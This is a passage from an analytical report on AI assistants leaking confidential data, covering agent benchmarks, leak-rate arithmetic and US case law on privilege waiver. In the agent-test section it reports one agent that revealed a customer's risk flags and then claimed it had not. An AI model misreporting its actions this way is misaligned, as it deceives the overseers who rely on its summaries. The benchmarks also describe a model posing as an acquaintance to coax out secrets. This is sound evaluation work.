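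Filters that have to infer what is confidential do much worse. Liu and colleagues cite one whose recall fell to 74% when users asked about a project without naming it. At that recall, the example company's assistant would leak about 1,030 times a month instead of 120.

### Agents that can open everything

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested agents on twelve routine jobs, such as preparing for new employees, handling refunds and writing a public help page. Baek, Noh and colleagues reported the results in June 2026 in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Three unnamed models did each job ten times in each institute's test environment, for a total of 720 runs. The agents could read files unrelated to the job, and no filter removed sensitive material.

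In one task, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes also included internal remarks that the agent's employer was considering suing that company, which only the employer's staff were supposed to know. An AI judge checked each run against a list of questions, such as whether any email to the other company contained those remarks.

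The next table shows how many runs failed at least one safety question. The exact 95% intervals come from the published counts.

| | Singapore's six jobs, run in Singapore | Singapore's six jobs, run in Korea | Korea's six jobs, run in Singapore | Korea's six jobs, run in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 29 of 60 (35–62%) | 26 of 60 (31–57%) | 30 of 56 (40–67%) | 33 of 55 (46–73%) |
| **Model B** | 0 of 60 (0–6%) | 1 of 60 (0–9%) | 22 of 55 (27–54%) | 24 of 51 (33–62%) |
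| **Model C** | 27 of 60 (32–58%) | 31 of 59 (39–66%) | 33 of 52 (49–76%) | 31 of 50 (47–75%) |

These figures are roughly miss rates, since every job contained something the agent could mishandle. They may overstate leaks, because some questions covered other mistakes, such as inviting the wrong people to a meeting. The institutes left out questions about steps the agent never reached, so an agent that failed to send an email got no credit for not leaking in it.

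Both institutes independently found that Model B was clearly safer than the other two models on Singapore's jobs. On Korea's jobs, it beat Model A by only about 13 percentage points, and the intervals overlap widely.

Even the clear result applies only to those six jobs, because repeated runs of the same job often ended the same way. In one job, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop asked for the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C always handled the delivery query correctly but always failed a safety question, while Model B never failed a safety question. If the six jobs were a random sample of office work, and Model B always handled them safely, it could still mishandle up to 39% of other jobs.

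While handling a refund, one agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags. It then listed them in its reply to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them. An auditor should therefore read what the assistant sent rather than rely on its summary.

People who rechecked a tenth of the runs disagreed with the AI judge on 0.7% of the questions in Singapore and 4.4% in Korea. TinyFish's summary gave a higher figure, 18% for disagreement over safety, perhaps because it described a different round of tests or counted differently.

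### Messages to the wrong reader

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a similar problem, using 125 invented office tasks. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. In each task, an employee asks an agent to send someone a message. The agent's searches can turn up four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not get, such as the lowest price a negotiator would accept. Another model, GPT-5.2, simulated the office software and judged which items reached the recipient.

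A task counted as a violation if the message disclosed at least one sensitive item. The violation rate ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3, so withholding recall, counted by task, was between about 49% and 84%. The leakage rate, which is the share of sensitive items disclosed, ranged from 6.1% to 26.7%. The two measures differ because each task had four sensitive items. If Grok-3 had leaked each item independently with a probability of 26.7%, it would have leaked something in 71% of tasks. The actual rate of 51% suggests that some tasks produced several leaks and others none.

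The paper gives no intervals for these rates, but its percentages imply 62 violations in 122 scored tasks for Grok-3 and 34 in 122 for GPT-5. Those counts give intervals of 42% to 60% for Grok-3 and 20% to 37% for GPT-5, so Grok-3 leaked more often on tasks of this kind. GPT-4o's 26 violations give an interval of 14% to 30%, which overlaps too much with GPT-5's to show which of the two leaks more often.

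The true rates may be higher, because the AI judge missed far more disclosures than it wrongly reported. But some of the labels are debatable. Three office workers checked a fifth of the tasks without seeing the labels, and one disagreed with 17.5% of the labels for what was safe to share.

A permission filter that checked only the sender's rights would have prevented none of these violations. Bhatt and colleagues recommend also checking the recipient's rights, but a filter that did both still could not remove the sender's private thoughts about a colleague from a message unless someone had marked them as restricted.

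### People with different rights

*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) used 48 invented people with nearly 32,000 documents, including messages, blog posts and purchase records. Each person had an assistant that answered others in their name, using an unfiltered search of their documents. Another model posed as an acquaintance and tried to learn a secret, such as plans for a surprise party. It either asked directly or steered the conversation towards the subject, for up to ten rounds. Such questioning is more persistent than most ordinary use.

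With basic instructions, the five models tested leaked in an average of 15.8% of conversations with people who weren't supposed to know the secret. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, 26.56% under direct questioning. If every conversation had lasted ten rounds with the same risk in each, the 15.8% average would correspond to about 1.7% per answer. The paper doesn't give the number of conversations behind these rates, so an exact confidence interval can't be calculated.

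A leak counted only if the whole secret came out, so the rates leave out many hints and approximations. But the AI judge sometimes counted partial disclosures. In a check of 100 conversations, it disagreed with a person seven times, always for this reason.

Srivastav and colleagues tested models on roles within a company and a hospital. Their company test has 10,000 questions from interns, business analysts, department managers and executives. The model sees a complete record, such as one about a software project, regardless of who asks. With written instructions alone, GPT-5.1 leaked in 17.9% of answers and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-14B leaked in 46.5%. After the researchers trained Qwen to match its answers to the user's role, it leaked in 6.3%.

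These figures need adjusting before they can be used as miss rates. A quarter of the company questions came from executives, who were allowed to see everything and so could not receive a leak. Excluding them raises the rates to about 24% for GPT-5.1, 62% for untrained Qwen and 8.4% for trained Qwen. In the hospital test, a third of the questions came from medical staff with full access. Excluding them raises GPT-5.1's published rate from 27% to about 40%, and trained Qwen's from 9.7% to 14.6%.

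The 10,000 company questions also lack variety, because they concern only 100 records, with about 100 questions on each. If the answers were independent, the interval around trained Qwen's 6.3% would be 5.8% to 6.8%. If answers about the same record have a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 answers carry only as much information as about 920 independent ones. The interval then widens to about 5% to 8%, and GPT-5.1's to about 15% to 21%, so trained Qwen still does better than GPT-5.1. But the training questions came from the same 100 records, so Qwen may have been trained on material that appeared in the test, and it could do worse on new files.

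Other role tests use more complicated rules. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) includes rules that bar certain roles from particular database tables and columns. It cites an earlier test, OrgAccess, in which even GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules interacted. The roles in the test by Srivastav and colleagues are simpler, because each has access to everything the role below it does. In a real company, a finance manager and a personnel manager may each have access to files that the other can't open.

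### Telling the model to be careful

PrivacyBench reports in its summary that assistants leaked in up to 26.56% of interactions and that a privacy prompt lowered leakage to 5.12%. These figures are not directly comparable because the first is the worst model's rate under direct questioning, while the second is an average over five models and both styles of questioning. With the prompt, the average fell from 15.8% to 5.12%, and the worst model's rate fell from 26.56% to 10.09%. The simple average of the ten published rates with the prompt is 6.1%, not 5.12%, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues may have given some models more weight.

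The instruction's effect also depended on the model. Under direct questioning, Llama 4 Maverick's leak rate fell from 18.7% to 0.5%, but Kimi K2's rose from 14.6% to 18.1%. A company can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

The search fetched a document containing a secret in about 62% of rounds with or without the instruction, so the improvement came from the models withholding secrets more often. When the researchers showed the models short conversations and asked whether each contained anything confidential, every model caught at least 160 of 161 secrets. But a model can recognise sensitive material without knowing who may have it, and these models often failed to act on what they recognised.

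In the CI-Work tests, GPT-5 committed violations in 34 of the 122 tasks, and in 26 when given a general instruction to withhold sensitive information. That difference could easily be chance, and the paper doesn't give the task-by-task results needed for a paired comparison. GPT-5 committed violations in 27 tasks when given a more detailed instruction to consider the relationship between sender and recipient before choosing what to share.

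Giving the model a specific checklist seems to help more. In a controlled set of 24 tasks in *DEPUTYBENCH*, a checklist raised success on tasks with restricted files to between 97.2% and 100%. The agents could look up the relevant facts and apply the access rule, but without the checklist they often opened a file without first noticing that it was restricted. A company could write checklists for predictable jobs, though probably not for every question an employee might ask.

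A second model can also edit the answer before the user sees it. When GPT-5.1 did this for untrained Qwen in the company test, the published leak rate fell from 46.5% to 10.4%. When Qwen edited its own answers, the rate fell only to 33.8%. Limiting answers to 50 words cut the rate to 23.9%, perhaps because a short answer has less room for details the user didn't need.

### Leaks and usefulness

An assistant that shares more of what people need may also share more of what they should not have. In the CI-Work tests, Fu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between violations and conveyance, the share of necessary items that reached the recipient. DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations but delivered only 53% of the necessary items, while Grok-3 had the most and delivered 95%.

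A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation, so the trade-off is weak. GPT-4.1 delivered almost as much as Grok-3 (94.6%) with about half the violation rate (25.9%). The privacy instruction reduced GPT-5's conveyance from 93% to 81%. In PrivacyBench, by contrast, the privacy prompt made the assistants more likely to share secrets with people allowed to know them. They wrongly withheld a secret in 27.8% of those conversations, down from 35.7%. That rate is still high and would annoy users who knew they were entitled to an answer.

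An assistant sometimes appears discreet only because its search failed to find the secret. In Zhang and Ma's tests, one ordinary search system left the conversation containing the secret out of its top ten results for 77% of the 73 questions that the assistant should not have answered.

Users can also push an agent into disclosing more. In the CI-Work tests, asking GPT-5 to be thorough increased violations, and naming specific sources nearly doubled them. But the published example of a request that names sources tells the agent to inform an employee that his manager may delay his promotion. That isn't a leak if the manager has the authority to reveal it and knowingly chooses to, though it may still be a bad idea, and an assistant could reasonably ask the manager to confirm it.

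### From a miss rate to a leak rate

Grok-3 had violations in half of the CI-Work tasks, but every task in that test included material that the agent could wrongly disclose. Most ordinary queries do not, so a company cannot assume that half of its assistant's answers will leak. To estimate the share that will, it has to multiply the miss rate by the prevalence of restricted-source queries.

For an assistant with a 5% miss rate, the calculation at two prevalences is:

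- 2% × 5% = 0.1%, or 200 leaks in 200,000 queries
- 0.1% × 5% = 0.005%, or 10 leaks in 200,000 queries

The next table applies the same calculation to some of the published results, leaving out the executives' questions in the company test. It shows what the leak rate would be if the models missed as often in real use as they did in the tests.

| | Miss rate | Leak rate at 2% prevalence | Leak rate at 0.1% prevalence |
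|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained Qwen, company test (Srivastav and colleagues)** | 8.4% | 0.17% | 0.008% |
| **GPT-5.1 with instructions, company test (Srivastav and colleagues)** | 24% | 0.48% | 0.024% |
| **GPT-5, office messages (Fu and colleagues)** | 28% | 0.56% | 0.028% |
| **Grok-3, office messages (Fu and colleagues)** | 51% | 1.0% | 0.051% |

Prevalence can matter more than the choice of model. Grok-3 at 0.1% prevalence would have a lower leak rate than trained Qwen at 2%, although Grok-3 missed six times as often. Prevalence also affects published tests of document-search systems. Liu and colleagues point out that many use encyclopedia articles and web pages, which contain little worth protecting, so a low leakage figure may reflect harmless material rather than a good defence. PrivacyBench is absent from the table because its rates are per conversation, and converting them would require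 knowing the share of conversations in which someone tries to learn a secret.

The leak rate is uncertain even if the test resembles the company's work. If 80 of 4,000 sampled queries are restricted-source, prevalence is between 1.6% and 2.5%. Multiplying that range by GPT-5's interval of 20% to 37% gives a leak rate between about 0.3% and 0.9%, with at least 90% confidence.

The test may also overstate or understate how often assistants leak in real use. CI-Work's generation instructions called for each sensitive item to be "highly relevant to the task topic (a 'trap')". Many restricted files in a company would be less relevant to the task, so the assistant might leak less often. But real conversations can be longer, and people who want an answer may keep asking.

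These miss rates also come from models that saw restricted material in every test case. If a company already has a permission filter, the rates apply only to material that gets past it. The example company's filter and other controls let through 120 leaks a month. If the model had data showing that the material was restricted in all 120 cases, adding a final check that missed 24% of leaks would reduce the total to about 29. But if the leaks came from overshared files, a check that relied on the same permission data would catch none of them.

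## What courts mean by reasonable review

No document review catches everything, so judges in American lawsuits have to decide how many mistakes are too many. They use separate standards for two kinds of mistake. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a producing party fails to hand over a relevant document, and Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies when it hands over a privileged one. The standards are easy to confuse because both depend on what counts as "reasonable".

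### How complete a search must be

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, *Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, a lawyer must normally sign every response to a document request. By signing, the lawyer certifies "after a reasonable inquiry" that the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable given the needs of the case. Rule 26(g) requires the information that each side must disclose without a request to be "complete and correct", but it does not require this of responses to requests. If a lawyer breaks the rule without substantial justification, the court must impose a sanction, such as an order to pay the other side's expenses.

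Rule 26 also limits discovery to what is proportional to the case. Judges consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the documents would help, and whether the burden of finding them outweighs the benefit. Suppose a party has found 75% of 50,000 relevant documents and would have to read another 100,000 documents to find 5,000 more relevant ones, which would take 4,000 hours at 25 documents an hour. A judge might order the extra work in a price-fixing case worth billions and refuse it in a dispute over one employee's dismissal.

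Judges accept that a review will miss some relevant documents. In a 2014 case about mortgage securities, quoted by Ahmadia and colleagues, a New York federal judge wrote that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process."

Many lawyers treat recall of 75% or 80% as enough to end a review. Ahmadia and colleagues call this a misconception, and the orders they cite support them. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first decision to approve machine-learning review, the judge thought courts were unlikely to approve a stopping point until the party had trained its software and checked the results, because only then would it be clear where the documents dropped from highly relevant to marginal. The 70% to 80% recall range in the 2018 Broiler Chicken order is not a fixed rule either.

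Later orders are no more specific. In 2024, a California federal court told the parties in the litigation over teenagers' social media addiction to "take reasonable steps to validate" their reviews, but did not say which steps. In the Uber passenger litigation the same year, the court required disclosure of recall and prevalence but declined to set a percentage for either. In the insulin-pricing litigation in 2025, the parties agreed that the review software needed validation but disagreed over which documents the test should cover.

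Leaving out the documents that a keyword search discarded can double the measured recall, so a fixed target would mean little unless the court also fixed the method of measurement. Some estimates are also too uncertain to compare with a target. Recall also ignores precision. With 95% recall and 10% precision, a party would hand over nine irrelevant documents for every relevant one.

### When a mistake waives privilege

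Before 2008, federal courts disagreed about whether an accidental disclosure waived privilege. *Victor Stanley, Inc. v. Creative Pipe, Inc* (Christin, 2009) describes three approaches. Strict courts treated nearly any disclosure as a waiver, because nobody can restore confidentiality once it is gone. Lenient courts usually found a waiver only if the party had meant to give up the privilege. The rest weighed several factors to decide whether the mistake was excusable.

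This uncertainty was expensive. *The Protective Order Toolkit* (Oot, 2009) reported that Verizon had spent more than $13.5 million reviewing and logging documents in a single matter, or about $5.60 for each of the 2.4 million documents collected. Oot directed electronic discovery at Verizon. Part of the money paid for finding relevant documents, but lawyers also feared that if they missed one privileged memo, they would lose the privilege for everything on the same subject.

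Congress chose the middle approach in September 2008. Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product; Limitations on Waiver*, a disclosure in a federal proceeding does not waive privilege if three conditions hold:

1. The disclosure was "inadvertent".
2. The holder of the privilege "took reasonable steps to prevent disclosure".
3. The holder "promptly took reasonable steps to rectify the error".

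The rule also removed the lawyers' worst fear, that an accidental disclosure would waive privilege for other documents on the same subject. A party that fails this test after an accidental disclosure loses the privilege only for what it disclosed.

The rule's drafting committee listed five factors from earlier cases in an explanatory note: the precautions the party took, the time it took to correct the error, the scope of discovery, the extent of the disclosure, and fairness. No single factor decides the outcome. Many judges use a slightly different list, which replaces the scope of discovery with the number of accidental disclosures. An error rate would be roughly the number of accidental disclosures divided by the scope of discovery, but each list includes only one of these quantities, and neither includes the rate itself.

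The committee added that judges may consider how many documents the party had to review, how much time it had, and whether it kept its records in good order before the lawsuit. A party does not have to recheck a production after sending it, but it must follow up on any obvious sign that it sent something privileged.

### Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe

The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2008) decided the best-known waiver case less than four months before Rule 502 became law. Creative Pipe had disclosed 165 documents it said were privileged. Its computer expert had searched 4.9 gigabytes of text files using about 70 keywords. Another 33.7 gigabytes were not searchable, and a lawyer read only the page titles of those files unless a title suggested that the file might be privileged.

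Creative Pipe implied that the 165 documents had been among the files it could not search. Victor Stanley replied that they were all text, and that it had searched the text files by keyword itself in about an hour with an ordinary desktop tool. Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm held that Creative Pipe had waived any privilege whichever account was true. As the party claiming privilege, Creative Pipe had to explain why its method was good enough, but it had not identified its keywords, shown that the people who chose them were qualified, or tested the results.

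Grimm counted the documents and remarked that this was not a case of one document slipping through. He did not calculate their share of the production, and nobody else can because the total is not available. He also held it against Creative Pipe that the opposing lawyers had discovered the mistake, about a week after receiving the files.

Grimm also warned lawyers against claiming privilege for too much. Inexperienced reviewers tend to do this, and judges who read the documents often find that far fewer qualify. A lawyer who withholds documents without a factual basis for each claim violates Rule 26(g) and risks sanctions, so a party cannot safely avoid waiver by withholding everything that looks doubtful.

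### Mt. Hawley v. Felman

Two years later, a West Virginia federal court applied Grimm's reasoning under the new rule. Felman Production, which was suing its insurers, had produced an email suggesting that it had asked customers to falsify business records to support its claim. It learned of the mistake when the insurers attached the email to a court filing. In 2010, lawyers at the firm Paul Weiss wrote that the insurers had then searched the production and found 980 more documents containing lawyer-client communications. Felman asked for 376 of them back. Those and the original email are probably the 377 documents that the magistrate judge counted.

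Felman had taken more care than Creative Pipe. Its lawyers tested their privilege search terms once on the company's email, then read each document the terms retrieved. But the software had failed to fully index one of the 13 database files they searched, and 328 of the 377 documents came from that file. The judge accepted that the fault had contributed to the disclosure, but the other 49 documents were disclosed for some other reason.

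Felman lost the privilege. K&L Gates' *Failure to Test Keywords by Sampling a Prominent Consideration in Court's Finding* sets out the judge's reasons. Felman's lawyers had not sampled their search results, although Grimm had called sampling both the privileged and the non-privileged piles the "only prudent way" to test a keyword search. Their firm should have known this, since it had joined the Victor Stanley case after the mistakes in that case were made. Felman had also taken five months over its production, so it could not blame time pressure.

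Felman produced at least 443,000 documents, so the 377 were at most 0.085% of the total, or about one in 1,175. The judge compared the raw count, rather than this rate, with the 165 in *Victor Stanley* and said that "more than double" showed a lack of care. That reasoning is weak if Felman's production was much larger than Creative Pipe's, because an equally careful party will make about ten times as many mistakes with ten times as many documents.

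It is also doubtful that sampling would have saved Felman. The Paul Weiss lawyers point out that the sample would have had to include one of the 377 documents. A random sample of 385 documents from the production would have missed all of them about 72% of the time, and Felman would have needed to read about 3,500 for a 95% chance of including one. Searching the finished production again with different software would have been a better check for this fault. The insurers' search found hundreds of privileged documents.

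When Felman objected, a district judge upheld the ruling. According to K&L Gates' *Felman Prod., Inc. v. Indus. Risk Insurers* (2010), he relied on the volume of privileged messages and on the "ridiculously high number of irrelevant communications". About 30% of the production had nothing to do with the case. A court can therefore also treat a poor search for relevant documents as evidence of a careless privilege review.

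### Software without a lawyer's review

According to the explanatory note to Rule 502, a party that screens for privilege with "advanced analytical software applications and linguistic tools" may have taken reasonable steps, depending on the circumstances. The committee wrote this in 2007, when lawyers mostly searched by keyword, and did not say how accurate the software had to be.

*Shire v. Amneal*, a 2014 New Jersey patent case, shows that software alone may not be enough. K&L Gates' *FRCP 26(b)(5)(B) or FRE 502*, a collection of case summaries, reports that the court found the defendants had not taken reasonable steps, and had waived the privilege, because they used analytical software with no attorney review. The court also faulted them for investigating only after the plaintiff warned them that the production seemed to contain privileged documents. K&L Gates gives no count of those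 documents, so no share can be calculated.

The ruling does not require lawyers to read every document. Felman's lawyers read only the documents their search terms retrieved, and the judge objected to the lack of testing, not to the use of search terms. In *Shire*, the defendants' reliance on software counted against them, but so did their slow response. The Sedona Conference, whose guidance Grimm cited with approval, calls for reasonable procedures against accidental production and encourages parties to use technology to identify and log privileged documents more cheaply.

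Generative AI makes the question more pressing, because a language model can classify a whole collection without a lawyer reading any of it. Ahmadia and colleagues (2026) say that no judicial precedent specifically addresses generative AI in document review. They argue that a party can defend it like older software, by testing it on a random sample and documenting the results. That fits Grimm's demand for a tested method the party can explain. But their article is mainly about relevance, and a judge who followed *Shire* could still ask why no lawyer had checked the documents before they went to the other side.

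### Cases in which privilege survived

In *Galena Street Fund v. Wells Fargo* (2014), the bank mistakenly disclosed 150 privileged documents in a production of about 208,000 (about 0.072%). A Colorado federal court held that the bank had not waived privilege. K&L Gates attributes the result to the bank's elaborate document review protocol and its prompt response to the error, and does not mention the court relying on the percentage.

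The disclosure in *Coburn v. Whitecap* (2009) was much smaller. Two experienced paralegals spent about five weeks reviewing 72,000 pages under a lawyer's direction. Whitecap produced 40,000 of those pages and mistakenly included three protected documents. The dispute concerned one email, which did not look like protected work product on its face. Whitecap's lawyer learned of the mistake when the other side asked the email's author about it at a deposition, and the lawyer objected immediately.

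The Illinois judge first considered the size of the production, because mistakes are inevitable when discovery is extensive. According to K&L Gates' *Court Articulates Analysis Under FRE 502, Finds No Waiver*, the judge added that a review can't be unreasonable "solely because a document slipped through". Otherwise Rule 502(b) would have no purpose, because it applies only after a protected document has been disclosed. The judge also disagreed with an Oregon court that had found a waiver after two emails were disclosed in about 40 feet of paper. That court had demanded "all reasonable means", but the rule requires only reasonable steps.

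Whitecap's share is hard to compare with Wells Fargo's because Whitecap's production was counted in pages and Wells Fargo's in documents. Wells Fargo's documents averaged between ten and eleven pages. If Whitecap's did too, it produced about 3,800 documents, and its three mistakes come to roughly 0.08% of them.

An Ohio federal court did consider the proportion in *American Coal v. Nova Scotia Power* (2009). Two attorneys had reviewed the documents, and one privileged email went out among more than 2,000 documents, or less than 0.05%. K&L Gates reports that the court held this proportion did not weigh in favour of waiver. The court also considered other factors, including that the email had not yet become integral to the litigation.

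Courts can also excuse human error after a careful reading. In *Thermoset v. Building Materials* (2015), a lawyer had personally identified some emails as privileged, but they still went out with about 1,000 other pages. According to K&L Gates' summary, the Florida court found that the steps taken to prevent disclosure were reasonable. In *CP Salmon v. Pritzker* (2017), also summarised by K&L Gates, the government kept its privilege because several levels of reviewers had checked a large record under time pressure and because it acted within three weeks of the disclosure.

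### Orders that avoid the waiver question

A party can ask the court for protection before it produces anything. Under Rule 502(d), a federal judge may order that disclosures connected with the case do not waive privilege. The judge doesn't need the other side's consent, and the order binds every other federal and state court. The committee wrote that such an order may apply "irrespective of the care taken by the disclosing party", so the parties don't have to argue about keywords or samples. In *Rajala v. McGuire Woods* (2013), for example, a Kansas federal court enforced its earlier 502(d) order and found that an accidental production had not waived privilege.

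A private agreement is weaker than a court order. Under Rule 502(e), it binds only the parties who made it, so someone suing the same company in another case could still argue that the company had waived the privilege. Its wording can also leave gaps. Felman and its insurers had agreed on a procedure for returning documents, but not that an accidental disclosure would leave the privilege intact, and they never had the agreement made into a court order. Creative Pipe had asked for a court-approved agreement but withdrew the request after Judge Grimm extended discovery by four months. Grimm said the agreement would have protected the company.

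Besides clawback, the parties can agree to a "quick peek". The requesting party looks through the files first and chooses what it wants, and the producing party then makes its privilege claims. Both arrangements reduce the review needed before production.

Even without an agreement, Rule 26(b)(5)(B) sets out how a party can ask for the return of a disclosed document it claims is privileged. After receiving notice of the claim, the other side must promptly return, set aside or destroy the document, and may not use it until the claim is settled. It may also give the document to the judge under seal for a decision. The rule does not determine whether the disclosure waived the privilege. In *Stinson v. City of New York* (2014), the city gave notice 14 days after disclosing two privileged documents. The plaintiffs wanted to keep a copy to contest the claim, but the court ordered them to return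 every copy.

Oot advises parties to take reasonable steps and also obtain a protective order, because having both gives the strongest protection. Review is still useful in practice when there is an order, because the opponent's lawyers can't forget what they have read. The Mt. Hawley judge called the disclosed email "a bell which cannot be unrung", since it had already shaped the insurers' requests and their questions to witnesses.

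### No stated error rate

The next table compares the waiver cases in which the number of disclosed documents is known.

| | Disclosed | Production | Share | How the court used the numbers | Privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Victor Stanley (2008)** | 165 documents | Total not stated | Unknown | More than a single slip | Lost |
| **Mt. Hawley (2010)** | 377 documents | At least 443,000 documents | At most 0.085% | More than double *Victor Stanley* | Lost |
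| **Galena Street (2014)** | 150 documents | About 208,000 documents | 0.072% | No reported reliance on the share | Kept |
| **Coburn (2009)** | 3 documents | 40,000 pages | Roughly 0.08% | Large production, few mistakes | Kept |
| **American Coal (2009)** | 1 document | Over 2,000 documents | Under 0.05% | Proportion did not favour waiver | Kept |

Felman lost its privilege and Wells Fargo did not, although their error rates were almost the same. At Felman's rate, Wells Fargo would have disclosed about 177 documents instead of 150. This difference can hardly explain the outcomes. The reported reasons are that the bank followed a detailed protocol and responded promptly, while Felman skipped a test that its lawyers should have known about.

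Making only a few mistakes doesn't guarantee that a party keeps the privilege either. In *Lee v. Chicago Youth Centers* (2014), the defendants lost the privilege for two emails. After learning of a possible problem, they had asked the vendor responsible for the production to look for privileged documents, and the vendor missed some. None of the defendants' lawyers had checked the documents. In *Gloucester Township Housing Authority v. Franklin Square Associates* (2014), the defendant also lost. It pointed to the size of its production but described no precautions, and it had produced the disputed letters twice and taken more than three months to act.

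The five cases in the table are too few to establish a safe limit, such as 0.07%, and they are not a random selection. A judge rules on waiver only when the other side notices a disclosure and refuses to give the document back, which is more likely when the document is damaging. The counts also include only the documents that someone noticed. Felman's count rose from one to 377 because the insurers searched the production, and a less thorough opponent would have left Felman with a lower apparent error rate.

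Like elusion, these shares don't determine recall on their own. Wells Fargo's 150 mistakes would mean a recall of 50% if it had correctly withheld 150 privileged documents, and 99% if it had withheld 15,000. In both cases, the mistakes would make up about 0.07% of the production.

The 70% to 80% recall in the Broiler Chicken order should not be used as a standard for privilege. If reviewers caught 75% of the privileged documents in a collection containing 10,000 of them, they would disclose 2,500, more than six times as many as Felman did. The order concerns relevant documents, which a party can usually produce later if it missed them the first time. Courts applying Rule 26 consider whether finding more relevant documents would be worth the cost, whereas under Rule 502(b) they consider what the party did to protect its privileged documents. High recall would not excuse a party that ignored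 a warning from the other side.

Statistics can still help a party under Rule 502(b). If Felman had read 3,500 randomly chosen documents before producing them and found nothing privileged, it could have shown the judge a test, a result and an upper limit of about 0.09% on its error rate. That would have answered the main criticism of its lawyers, even if the sample had missed all 377 documents by chance. But the judge would still have had to decide whether the whole process was reasonable. No court in these waiver cases named an error rate that would have been low enough.

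## What leak rate could be acceptable

A company might still cite the waiver cases to argue that its assistant's leak rate is acceptable. Wells Fargo kept its privilege after mistakenly disclosing 0.072% of a production, and the example company's assistant leaks on 0.06% of queries.

That argument depends on three claims: the law excuses some mistakes in a careful privilege review, it therefore accepts some rate of mistakes, and an assistant's leak is no worse than the disclosure of a privileged document. The cases support only the first claim.

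### What the legal standard offers

Rule 502(b) requires reasonable steps, not perfect ones, and the same standard is sensible for assistants. A company that required proof of a zero leak rate could never use an assistant, because no sample can prove that. A zero-leak requirement would also rule out email, since employees sometimes send files to the wrong person. The fair comparison is with the leaks that happen when people share information without an assistant.

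Judges also weigh the cost of a precaution against what is at stake. A company can reasonably spend more on protecting medical records than on protecting the name of an internal project.

Sampling counts as evidence of care, and Felman lost its privilege partly because its lawyers had not sampled their search results. A company that has read a random sample of its assistant's answers and fixed the problems it found can show what it did to prevent leaks, which it couldn't do if it had only relied on its vendor's assurances.

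### Excusing a mistake is not approving a rate

When the court let Wells Fargo keep its privilege, it decided the consequences of a mistake the bank had already made. It did not permit the bank to include another 150 privileged documents in its next production.

Felman lost its privilege at almost the same error rate, so a company can't defend its assistant by pointing to the rate alone.

### How a leak differs from a disclosed document

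A party that discloses a privileged document can get it back, and a court can keep it out of the lawsuit, where it would usually do the most damage. If an assistant shows a sales analyst a colleague's salary, nobody can make the analyst forget it. A company can remedy some other leaks, for example by changing a leaked password, so it makes sense to treat leaks that nobody can undo as more serious.

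An assistant also keeps answering questions, so its leaks accumulate. Wells Fargo made its 150 mistakes in one production, whereas the example company's assistant leaks 120 times a month, or 1,440 times a year. This makes more care reasonable, because a repair continues to prevent leaks. Suppose a week's work on the access lists would prevent ten leaks a month. Over two years, it would prevent 240 leaks, whereas the same work might prevent only ten mistakes in a single production.

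The person harmed by a leak often had no say in how much risk to accept. In privilege review, the party that decides how carefully to check is usually the one that loses the privilege if the check fails. By contrast, the regional manager whose bonus leaks didn't choose the assistant and may get little benefit from it. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on protecting its employees' records. This objection is much weaker when the leak concerns the company's own secrets, such as the lowest price it would accept from a customer.

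The last difference is that a permission check can in principle be exact. If an access list bars the analyst from the memo and the assistant reveals it anyway, the assistant has a defect. The company should fix it even if the overall leak rate is very low, just as a bank would fix a program that occasionally paid money into the wrong account.

Other leaks come from errors of judgment. Someone has to decide who should have access to each file, and whether a vague answer gives away a restricted fact. Even careful people will get some of these decisions wrong, so a tolerated leak rate is easier to justify here. Wrong access lists fall in between. A company can correct any list it knows to be wrong, but checking every list for 100,000 files may cost more than it is worth.

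The company can therefore borrow the law's way of judging care, which is to ask whether the company took precautions suited to the stakes, tested them and responded to what it found.

### Do missed documents matter?

Someone might also defend a moderate leak rate by arguing that the items a screen misses rarely contain anything new. Roitblat (2022) makes this argument about relevant documents in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, reasoning that a search can miss many of them without missing much information because several documents often contain the same facts.

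Suppose a search found 50,000 relevant documents and a certain topic appears in none of them. By the rule of three, that topic probably appears in fewer than 0.006% of relevant documents. If recall was 80%, the search missed 12,500 relevant documents. A topic that appears in exactly 0.006% of relevant documents has a 53% chance of appearing at least once in the 12,500 that were missed, but only a 5% chance of being absent from the 50,000 that were found. The chance of both is the product, 2.6%. At 50% recall it is 4.75%, and Roitblat concludes that there is less than a 5% chance of finding even one more significant piece of information.

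Roitblat also tested the idea on two collections. The first was several thousand messages that researchers had checked for racial slights and similar remarks. Two classifiers each reached about 80% recall, and the messages they found covered all 100 topics. The second was nearly 12 million web pages in 64 categories, the rarest of which appeared on about one page in 714,000. Roitblat shuffled the pages 2,000 times and counted how many it took each time to see every category. In 95% of the shuffles, 2.2 million pages, or 18.4% of the collection, were enough.

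These results are good evidence that a search with moderate recall will usually find the main themes, but weaker evidence that it will find single facts, which can be much rarer than any of the 64 categories. The 5% figure also applies to one topic with one particular prevalence. If a topic appears in one relevant document in 100,000, and the search found 50,000 relevant documents and missed 50,000, the chance that the topic appears only among the missed documents is about 24%. In a case with many facts this rare, the search would probably miss some of them entirely. Roitblat acknowledges that the analysis doesn't account for a topic's importance.

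The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study were satisfied with their searches, and Roitblat also takes this as a sign that low recall may be enough. It is weak evidence, because the lawyers greatly overestimated how much they had found.

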